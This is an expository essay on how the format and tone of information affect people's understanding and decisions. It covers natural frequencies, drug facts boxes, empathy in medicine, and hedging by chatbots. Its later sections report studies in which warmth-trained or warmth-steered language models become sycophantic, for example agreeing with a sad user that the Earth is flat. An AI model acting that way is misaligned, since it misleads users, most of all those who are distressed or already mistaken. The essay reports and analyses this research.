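The answer is fairly easy to see in counts. Out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who are well, about 89 also test positive. So of the 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill, or about 9%.

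With percentages, the reader needs Bayes' formula, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared:

P(ill | positive) = P(ill) × P(positive | ill) / [P(ill) × P(positive | ill) + P(well) × P(positive | well)]

= (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09)

= 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891)

≈ 0.092

Multiplying the top and bottom of the third line by 1,000 gives 9 / (9 + 89.1), which is the calculation with counts before rounding. Apart from the rounding, the two versions contain the same information, but someone who starts from the percentages has to do the multiplications that the writer of the counts has already done.

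The percentages can also mislead. The 90% refers to 10 people and the 9% to 990, so comparing them directly makes a positive test look far more alarming than it is. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, since only 10 people are ill and so only 9 ill people test positive. A reader can ignore the 10, the 990 and the 1,000 and compare only the 9 and the 89.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made this argument in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). Such counts are now usually called natural frequencies, because a doctor who kept a tally of 1,000 patients would end up with them. Some whole-number counts are not natural frequencies. "90 out of 100 ill people and 9 out of 100 healthy people test positive" treats the two groups as equally large, so the reader still has to account for how rare the disease is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that figures scaled in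 this way would be no easier to use than percentages.

Sixty students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' formula, each attempted 15 problems in two versions, one with natural frequencies and one with percentages, in sessions a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if it was exact to the nearest percentage point and the student's written working showed a valid method. The students solved 46% of the problems with natural frequencies and 16% with percentages.

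The researchers also wrote shorter versions that gave only the two numbers a solver needs. For the disease above, these would be 9 and 98 in counts, or 0.9% and 9.8% in percentages. The students solved 50% of the short problems when the numbers were counts and 28% when they were percentages. The short versions leave only one step in either format, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Part of the advantage of counts may come from working with whole numbers, or from being able to picture the people they stand for.

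The most common mistake was to multiply the frequency of the disease by the test's detection rate, which in the example gives 0.9%. The next most common was to give the detection rate itself, 90%. A patient who made the first mistake would hardly worry about a positive test, while one who made the second would think they were almost certainly ill. Doctors make similar mistakes. In an older survey that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at between 70% and 80%, although the figures available to them implied 7.8%.

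### Why most people still get it wrong

Later studies found the same advantage but much lower scores. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, presented an early version of a meta-analysis that pooled 90 comparisons from 30 papers. In the version they published in 2017, an average of 4% of people solved the problems when the numbers were given as percentages, and 24% did when they were given as natural frequencies.

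A diagram helps about as much as a change of format. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, visual aids raised success from 4% to 26% with percentages and from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies. Researchers have argued for decades about why natural frequencies help. Gigerenzer and his colleagues think that people evolved to learn from counts of events. Others think that counts help because they show which group is part of which, and that anything else that shows this should help too. The figures for diagrams favour the second view, as do experiments the paper describes, in which more realistic icons made no difference and diagrams helped only if they clarified a relationship that the text had left obscure.

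One reason for the many failures is that people don't use the counts they are given. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked students to write down their calculations and found that many had converted the counts back into percentages, which made the problem harder. In one of their examples, all 10 heroin addicts in a population of 100,000 have fresh needle marks, as do 190 of the other 99,990 people. The proportion of people with needle marks who are addicts is therefore 10 out of 200. Weber and colleagues suspect that school is to blame, because German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities and may think that counts aren't proper mathematics.

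*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* points out that natural frequencies usually require adding just two whole numbers, which children can do, yet many people lack the understanding or the patience for it. Performance drops sharply when a problem needs more than one operation, even if each is easy. In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. However, Fenwick and colleagues cite a study in which most fourth graders gave exact answers to such problems when they also had pictures of the people to count.

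Training can achieve more than a change of format. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out from percentages how likely breast cancer was after a positive mammogram. After they learned to turn percentages into natural frequencies, 87% could. The doctors did the conversion themselves, so this is evidence for teaching a method. In another experiment that Fenwick and colleagues review, people who had learned to use Bayes' formula solved about 60% of problems straight after the training but only about 20% five weeks later, while people who had learned to draw up counts kept their high scores. With a reward for remembering the formula, however, the group taught it stayed at about 70%.

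Natural frequencies don't suit every question, because the best format for a number depends on what the reader wants to know. For example, a table of percentages may already show a patient how common it is to have breast cancer and also test positive, while with counts the patient may have to find and combine two numbers. In a comparison of five ways of presenting such problems, percentages gave better results in three.

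Almost all these experiments test whether people can do a calculation that most patients don't need to do. If the writer knows the question, the simplest presentation is the finished answer, "of 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill", which leaves nothing to add up or convert. A test of mental arithmetic can't show whether reading that sentence changes a patient's decision about a biopsy.

### Drug facts boxes

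Two trials from 2009 did ask people to choose. The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin had developed the drug facts box, a one-page table of the benefits and side effects people had with and without a drug. With their colleague Gilbert Welch, they tested it against the "brief summary" that normally accompanies drug advertisements in the United States. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, the participants were aged 35 to 70, and 231 of them received advertisements for two heartburn drugs in one trial, while 219 received advertisements for two heart drugs in the other. In each trial, one group got the usual summaries and the other got facts boxes, and both groups answered questions by post.

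One of the heartburn drugs was clearly more effective. Woloshin told KPBS (2014) that 68% of people with the boxes picked it, compared with about 30% of those with the standard information. Dartmouth Medicine reported that in the trial of heart drugs, 72% of people with boxes could correctly say how much a drug called Concor reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without them. Of those without boxes, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

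These are the largest effects in this field, but they may come mostly from the content of the boxes rather than the layout. The boxes included figures on how well each drug worked, which people need in order to pick the better one and which the usual summaries left out. HCPLive quotes the researchers as saying that most people without the data chose wrongly, but "when given the data, most made the right choice." The trials would have needed a third group, given the same figures in a paragraph, to measure the effect of the table itself. The choices were also hypothetical, since participants had no heartburn to treat and no doctor who might change their minds.

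The evidence has grown slowly since then. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* describes a German guideline on health information for which only two randomised trials of fact boxes were eligible. Both showed benefits, but they were small, and the guideline made no clear recommendation. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, a randomised survey, compared standard leaflets with alternatives, including versions of the drug facts box. Standard leaflets make it hard to tell whether the drug causes a listed symptom or people would have had it anyway, and the survey addressed this problem.

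A fixed table can also improve an answer by changing what its author includes. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026), which Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a facts box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The box shows that in the two main trials combined, patients on the drug did not do meaningfully better than those on a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning. It also gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding. A writer could describe the drug at length in ordinary prose without mentioning the size of the benefit, but in a table with a placebo column, the omission would leave a visible gap. An experiment that keeps the content fixed would not detect this gain, because the layout improves the answer by changing its content.

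### Lists, tables and graphs

Researchers on learning use the term "signals" for cues, such as headings, bold type and numbered steps, that direct a reader to the important parts of a text or show how it is organised. The bold warning on the New York summons and the headline on the tax notice are both signals. But both documents also changed in other ways, such as a new order or a shorter text, so neither experiment can show what effect the signals had alone.

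The painkiller label with separate lines is closer to a test of a list against prose. It helped people keep to the daily limit but not space their doses. A list separates its items, which helps someone who needs one item much more than someone who has to combine several. Tables may be better for comparing things. *Communicative and Discursive Perspectives on the Medication Experience* mentions some evidence that tables of drug information work better than bulleted highlights or questions and answers, though it also notes that readers are still far from satisfied with medicine labels and leaflets.

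A small experiment in *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the layout of language models' output. Language models usually write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and several models may reach different answers through different reasoning. Anyone checking them has to find where the reasoning diverges. The paper's system collects 12 pieces of reasoning from four models, merges the steps that mean the same thing, and draws the result as a graph, with a number next to each step showing how many of the 12 included it. On one question about US tax law, the 12 split six to six. The graph showed that both sides started from the same facts and that the wrong answer depended on a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217, a step that appeared in only two of the 12.

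Parulekar and colleagues gave 18 people questions about such disagreements. The participants had to find the main step behind the most popular answer and the step where two answers diverged, using the graphs, a tally of the models' votes, or the transcript of a debate between models.

| Format | Correct | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 82% | 3.4 minutes |
| Vote tally | 82% | 5.1 minutes |
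| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes |

People were about as accurate with the graph, but it saved them at least a minute per question, and 14 of the 18 participants said they would prefer it in future. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference in accuracy in either direction. The formats also differed in content, because only the graph showed how many pieces of reasoning supported each step. The experiment did not measure how people decided which answer to believe, and finding the point of disagreement is only part of that decision.

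If the researchers had recorded only correct answers and preferences, they would have missed the time the graph saved, and it would have seemed to please people without helping them. The benefit of the lists that reward models score highly in chatbot answers could be missed in the same way. Some of those lists may let a reader find the same fact in half the time and others may only look tidy, but counting correct answers would not reveal the difference.

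## Does a warm or optimistic tone help?

A doctor's manner can change how a patient's body responds to what the doctor says, at least in a laboratory. *Harnessing the Placebo Effect* (Howe, Goyer and Crum, 2017) reports an experiment in which a trained assistant played a healthcare provider. She pricked the skin of 164 healthy volunteers with histamine, which causes a mild allergic reaction with an itchy bump, and then rubbed in a plain moisturising cream. She told some volunteers, "This cream is going to stop the reaction" (quoted in *Placebo and the law of identification*), and told the others that it would make the reaction worse.

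The provider also varied her manner. To seem warm, she introduced herself, used the volunteer's name, made eye contact and sat closer, in a room with friendly posters. To seem cold, she did none of this and stared at her computer. To seem competent, she spoke confidently and made no mistakes. To seem incompetent, she used filler words and put the blood pressure cuff on upside down. Each volunteer saw one of the four combinations, and all the visits took the same time. According to The Psychologist, the provider traced the bump several times, and a research assistant who didn't know what each volunteer had experienced measured the tracings.

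Write Y for the growth of the bump, which depends on the provider's claim and on her manner p. The effect of the claim under a given manner is then

D(p) = E[Y("worse", p)] − E[Y("better", p)]

When the provider was both warm and competent, D was clearly above zero, meaning that volunteers who expected relief had smaller bumps than those who expected the opposite. When she was neither, the claim made no difference. When she was only warm or only competent, D was in between, and about the same in both cases.

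So the warm manner changed how much the provider's claim mattered, rather than acting as a treatment in its own right. It did this even though both claims were false, since moisturiser neither stops nor worsens an allergic reaction. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* (Howe, Leibowitz and Crum, 2019), a later review of this experiment and similar ones, suggests that people find a warm and competent provider more believable, and so expect the treatment to do what she says it will.

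Optimism is harder to classify as presentation than warmth is. "This will help" is a prediction that a patient usually couldn't have worked out from the rest of the advice, so it counts as content by the test used earlier. Optimism can help even when there is no treatment. *Physician assurance reduces patient symptoms* summarises an experiment with 76 adults in which a single reassuring sentence reduced the symptoms of the same kind of skin prick. Adding such a sentence changes what the patient knows or believes, even if it sounds like mere kindness.

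Two of the experiments in the 2019 review involved patients rather than healthy volunteers, but neither tested warmth alone. In one, 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome had sham acupuncture, in which the needles never pierce the skin. Those whose practitioner was friendly, confident and attentive reported more relief than those whose practitioner said they could not converse. In the other, 117 people with chronic low back pain received real or sham electrical therapy. Both treatments had better results with a warmer therapist, but the warm therapist stayed for about 30 minutes and the other for five. The extra 25 minutes of attention might have helped patients regardless of its tone.

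### Empathy in ordinary consultations

*Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) combined 28 randomised trials with 6,017 patients. Only seven of the trials tested empathy. On average, patients of the more empathetic practitioners did 0.18 standard deviations better on pain, anxiety or satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 57% of these patients did better than the average patient in the comparison group (50% would mean no benefit).

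Positive expectations had a larger effect on what patients felt than on physical outcomes. The benefit was 0.43 standard deviations in 18 trials that measured psychological outcomes, mostly pain, and 0.18 in 11 trials that measured physical outcomes, such as lung function or length of hospital stay. Patients usually know how their practitioner treats them, and those told that their pain will ease may report less pain partly to be agreeable. That could explain some of the gap, though it can hardly explain an earlier discharge from hospital.

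The figure for empathy combines very different trials. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* (Smith, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) examined how the practitioners in each trial had learned empathy and what they had learned to do. In the table, a negative difference means patients did better with more empathy.

| Patients | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Irritable bowel syndrome, sham acupuncture | Full, friendly consultation against a restricted one | −0.52 |
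| General practice | Trained against untrained doctors | −0.35 |
| Osteoarthritis pain | Trained against untrained doctors | −0.19 |
| Cancer, hearing bad news | Trained against untrained oncologists | −0.16 |
| Nursing staff with back pain | Interviewer who validated their experience against one who didn't | −0.13 |
| Waiting for day surgery | Extra empathy and five more minutes against a neutral visit | −0.02 |
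| Back pain, real or sham acupuncture | Empathetic against non-empathetic consultation | +0.16 |

The largest effect comes from a trial whose comparison group had an unusually curt practitioner, so it may reflect the harm of coldness as much as the benefit of warmth. The second largest comes from a trial that measured satisfaction with the consultation rather than a health outcome. The behaviour taught most often in the training, in five of the seven trials, was explaining the treatment. Smith and colleagues count this as empathy because it helps patients feel supported, but explanations also give patients information. The seven trials therefore can't show what effect a kinder tone would have if the doctor said the same things in the same amount of time.

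A later trial had nearly eight times as many patients as the average trial in the meta-analysis, and its results were less encouraging. *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners* (Bishop, Becque and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Talking in Primary Care trial, which randomly assigned 53 general practices in England and Wales to receive an online course or carry on as usual. The course took less than an hour and taught doctors, nurses and physiotherapists to express empathy and "realistic optimism", which means telling patients, where it is true, that a plan is likely to help. Patients didn't know that anyone had taken a course, and the researchers didn't tell practitioners which of their patients were in the trial.

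Of the 1,682 patients, 806 had joint, back or muscle pain that they rated at 4 or more out of 10. Their average pain over the next six months differed by 0.06 points between the two groups (97.5% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.31). The researchers had set one point as the smallest difference that would matter to a patient. There was also no clear difference in enablement, a measure of how able patients feel to cope with their symptoms and look after themselves, either among these patients or among the 876 who came for other reasons.

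These results conflict with the meta-analysis less than they seem to. Patients' pain scores at the start of the trial had a standard deviation of 1.6, so a benefit of 0.18 standard deviations would be about 0.3 points out of 10. The trial's results make a much larger effect unlikely, but an effect of about 0.3 points is at the limit of what the trial can rule out. Either way, the average effect on pain is too small for most patients to notice.

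The course may have failed because it didn't make practitioners warmer, so its failure doesn't show that warmth is useless. Of the 115 practitioners in the trained practices, 111 completed all three modules. They also became more confident in their ability to convey empathy and optimism, and most of this gain remained after 34 weeks. But a practitioner can feel more empathetic without patients noticing any change, just as readers can feel they understand a text better without answering more questions correctly. The trial relied on what practitioners and patients reported, not on independent scoring of recorded consultations.

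The most relevant of these reports are the patients' ratings of their practitioner's empathy, collected in the week after the consultation. Similar ratings in the two groups would suggest that the course had not changed the consultations enough to test whether empathy reduces pain. If the trained practitioners were rated higher, that would be stronger evidence against an effect, because their patients would have noticed the extra warmth and still been in as much pain as the other group.

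The practitioners may also have had little room to improve. In a typical practice, only about 38% of those eligible took part, and people who volunteer for a trial of communication skills are probably better at communicating than those who don't. If so, the trial compared pleasant practitioners with slightly more pleasant ones, whereas the skin-prick experiment compared a kind provider with one who ignored the volunteer. The shortness of the course is a less convincing explanation, because doctors in the general practice trial with the second-largest effect had only five to ten minutes of instruction, followed by up to two hours of recording and reviewing their own consultations. But that trial measured satisfaction, which may be easier to change than back pain over six months.

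The trial is therefore good evidence that a short course of this kind doesn't relieve pain, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a cold doctor became warm.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Researchers can control a chatbot's manner much more precisely than a doctor's. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this by changing the numbers inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one of which tried to build a relationship with the user while the other avoided it. They then trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and the second kind more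 likely when subtracted:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, with λ at five settings from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly). At 0, the model behaves as usual. Steering is harder for users to override than a written instruction to be friendly, though an instruction would have been simpler. When the researchers simulated users asking the chatbot to behave differently, models with written instructions changed their manner by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while a strongly steered model changed by less than 0.25. In a first study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings. Their ratings of friendliness rose steadily with λ, and the replies remained about equally coherent.

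In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a chatbot setting, a topic (personal matters or government policy), and a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones over the month, on scales from 0 to 100.

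| Measure | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| Felt understood by and connected to the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People liked the friendly chatbots more but didn't find them any more helpful. Friendly chatbots' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people warmed to the cold ones. Attachment, however, grew over the month. People felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the friendlier settings. Most of these effects peaked at a friendliness setting of λ = 0.5, and people liked the most intensely friendly chatbot less.

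The friendly chatbots slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this effect also shrank over the month. After four weeks, the friendly and cold groups did not differ in emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These combined scores came from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Both intervals exclude even a benefit as small as the one Howick and colleagues found for empathy in medicine, though the outcomes differ.

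A friendly chatbot might still help someone who is lonely or in distress. The participants were a cross-section of the public, the researchers paid them to talk to the chatbot for a few minutes a day, and the chatbot had no training in therapy. But in this experiment, a friendly tone clearly raised ratings and attachment without improving health. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the friendly tone a month later.

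However, the settings changed more than tone. At the friendly end, the chatbot told jokes, simulated emotions and claimed experiences it couldn't have had. Some of the attachment may have come from these false claims rather than from kind wording.

A warm manner might still help people do things they find hard, such as exercising more. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three versions of a fitness coach on WhatsApp, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was instructed not to show empathy, and another used the model's ordinary manner. The third responded to cues such as self-criticism in the way healthcare staff had responded to similar messages in an earlier study. Participants used each version in turn, a week at a time, for six weeks.

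Participants reported 99 more steps a day at the end of a week with the most empathetic coach than at the start, and 96 fewer after a week with the unempathetic one. But they rated the unempathetic coach's advice as more useful, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.87. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this isn't good evidence that ratings are a poor guide to which coach gets people walking. The margins of error on the changes in steps were about 800 for the empathetic coach and 1,300 for the unempathetic one. A review of 19 trials of older fitness chatbots found that they added about 735 steps a day on average, so this experiment could have missed a difference between coaches as large as the effect of having a chatbot at all.

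The analysis included only 13 of the 33 people who started, and 16 had dropped out before trying all three versions. The participants were mostly young women, reported their own steps, and had trouble telling the versions apart. The average number of steps over all weeks was highest with the ordinary version (5,217, against 4,885 for the most empathetic and 4,741 for the unempathetic one). The clearest result in favour of empathy is that people's intention to follow the advice improved faster over the six weeks with the empathetic coach, by about 0.01 points a day on a five-point scale. With so many measures and so few people, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

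### Agreeing with right and wrong answers

If warmth makes people more likely to believe a claim, as in the skin-prick experiment, it should matter a great deal whether the claim is true. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested a warm chatbot on both true and false claims. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question appeared next to a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

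Half of the design depended on keeping the content fixed. The researchers had the neutral chatbot produce a right and a wrong answer to each question, then had a warm chatbot rewrite both, adding "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words and emojis in the middle, and a friendly offer to explore the topic further at the end. The facts were meant to stay the same, so this is closer to a test of tone alone than the month-long experiment was.

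When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer (p = 0.030). For someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot, that means a rise from 50% to about 67%. When the chatbot was right, the estimated rise was almost the same, from 50% to about 66%, though it just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues present the first result as evidence that warmth causes overreliance, but the two results together suggest that people agreed more with the warm chatbot whether or not it was right. Warmth didn't clearly change how often they checked other sources or how many questions they got right overall.

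The effect on accuracy depends on how often the chatbot is right. Let q be the share of its answers that are right, a the chance that a person accepts an answer, and s the chance that someone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. If warmth raises a equally for right and wrong answers, the share of questions that people get right is

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a) × s

Suppose that warmth raises a from 60% to 70% and that s is 50%. If the chatbot is right half the time, as in the experiment, people's accuracy rises from 40% to 42.5%. If it is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises from 56% to 64.5%. These figures are only an illustration, but warmth could make people follow more wrong answers in this way without making them less accurate overall. An experiment in which half the chatbot's answers are wrong will therefore probably make warmth look less useful than it would be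 with a reliable chatbot.

This kind of gain doesn't require people to judge answers any better. A confident tone could raise agreement in the same way, and a person who trusts every answer a little more is no better at rejecting the wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that a warm chatbot is right as often as a neutral one. The researchers ensured this by rewriting finished answers, but it may not be true of a model that has learned to be warm.

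### Can training change the tone alone?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of training models on warmer replies. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained GPT-4o and four smaller models with published weights on the rewritten replies. They used supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce text like the examples it is trained on.

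Next, they asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes in all four areas. The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. That is still a large increase, since the original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The increase was larger for some kinds of message than for others.

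| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user says that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry and agrees that the Earth is flat. Agreeing with a user's belief whether or not it is correct is called sycophancy. Users who were sad or already mistaken were the most likely to get a wrong answer, and a standard test made up only of questions would not reveal this.

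Several other things could have caused the errors. Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so the researchers also tested broad knowledge, school mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. Controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

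The most informative control was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made fewer errors than the warm models throughout. The warm models' extra errors therefore don't come simply from fine-tuning on rewritten conversations. The researchers also told the original models to be warm, without any training. This increased errors in some cases, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with training.

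The comparison with cold training doesn't establish which part of warmth causes the harm. The cold replies were more direct as well as less kind, and a model that has learned to be direct may be more willing to contradict a user. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in other ways. Their definition of warmth also included "validating language". A good therapist can validate a person's feelings without confirming their beliefs, but a model trained on a few thousand examples may not learn the distinction. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep the content of each reply, but they compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction when it made a reply friendlier, the models would have learned to do the same.

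Kirk and colleagues found something similar with a different method. As they turned the steering from its coldest setting to its warmest, a measure of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. Over the range of settings they used with participants, scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. This fits the idea that warmth mainly affects whether a model contradicts the user, not what it can work out. The friendly chatbots in their experiment on people were probably more agreeable as well as warmer, so participants may have liked them partly for taking their side.

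Lower chatbot accuracy could cancel the benefit of greater trust. In the earlier calculation, a warm tone raised people's accuracy from 56% to 64.5% when the chatbot was right 90% of the time. If training for warmth raises the chatbot's error rate by 7.4 percentage points, people's accuracy rises only to about 60%, and the share who accept a wrong answer rises from 6% to 12%. If people already accept 90% of answers and warmth raises this to 95%, the same increase in errors reduces their accuracy from 81.5% to about 79%. Warmth is therefore most likely to do harm where users already trust the chatbot.

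Current models may not have the same problem, since all five models in the experiment date from 2024 and large developers use more elaborate training than a single round of fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they did not test either. The rewritten answers in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues show that an answer can be both warm and accurate. In that experiment, the facts were settled before anyone added the warmth, and the researchers could compare the two versions. A model trained to be warm produces the tone and the facts together, so there is no neutral version to compare its answer with unless someone asks another model for one.

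## Does confident wording help people decide well?

People follow confident advice more readily than hesitant advice, which can make their decisions better or worse. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 80% of a user's questions correctly. The user alone would get 50% right, both on the questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. For each question, the user either adopts the model's answer or relies on their own judgement.

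If the model always sounds confident, suppose the user follows it 90% of the time. If it always hedges, they follow it 50% of the time. If its wording is calibrated, so that it sounds sure when it is probably right and doubtful when it may be wrong, they follow 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The share of questions the user gets right is then:

Always confident: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

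Always hedged: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

Calibrated: 0.8 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) + 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.84

A user who followed every answer would be right 80% of the time. Only calibrated wording improves on that, because it changes which answers the user rejects. When users reject an answer, they decide correctly half the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. With calibrated wording, rejecting right answers lowers their accuracy by 2 percentage points, and rejecting wrong ones raises it by 6. With constant hedging, the loss is 20 points and the gain is 5.

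Constant hedging does badly here because the model is right more often than the user is alone. If the model were right 50% of the time and the user alone 74%, constant hedging would do better than constant confidence, with users deciding correctly 62% of the time instead of 52%.

The advantage of calibrated wording depends on how often users deciding alone can correctly answer the questions the model gets wrong. If they never could, calibrated wording would lead to 78% correct answers, which is worse than always following the model. But they only need to get more than one in six of those questions right for calibrated wording to do better.

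The example also works only if a few words can change how often people follow an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) supports this with a trivia task. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". The task did not use real model answers, and every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Even so, the differences are too large for chance to explain.

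Calibrated wording counts as content under the test used earlier, because readers can learn from it how likely the answer is to be right. A phrase that the model adds to every answer doesn't give them this information.

### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in July 2023, four of them right and four wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges carried no information about whether an answer was right, because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. They changed nothing else in the answers. Participants could also use any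 other source.

People who saw unhedged answers agreed with the model 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. People who saw no model answers had the highest accuracy, 74.2%, and took less time. Nearly all of them searched the web, compared with about a fifth of those who saw unhedged answers.

The model was right only half the time, so we would expect anything that made people follow it less to help them. It is more useful to look at how hedging affected people's responses to right and wrong answers separately.

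| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No model answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Model answers, never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.9% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

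Let h be the chance that an answer is right. Within the first-person group, adding a hedge to that answer changes a user's accuracy by

8.4 × (1 − h) − 3.7 × h

percentage points. This is positive when h is below about 0.7. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives about 0.57. These thresholds are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, and people might react differently to a model they had found to be reliable. But they suggest that a model that is right 80% of the time should leave most of its answers unhedged and hedge the doubtful ones.

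Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only the first-person group differed clearly from people who saw no hedges, but the two hedged groups did not differ clearly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, an impersonal hedge reduced agreement with an answer more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than a first-person hedge did (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The first-person group also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge, so a model that sometimes says "I'm not sure" may make people more careful with all its answers.

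The group that saw first-person hedges got the most questions right but least wanted to use the system. Their desire to use it was 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no hedges and 3.36 in the group that saw impersonal ones. One participant called the system "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Calibrated wording requires some signal within the model of which answers are doubtful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this signal reaches the user. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers used the probability of the chosen letter (A, B, C or D) as the model's confidence. For short trivia answers, they asked the model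 whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

People saw the question and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared people's estimates with the probabilities in two ways.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The researchers sorted the estimates into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

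ECE = Σ (share of estimates in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − share of right answers in the bin|

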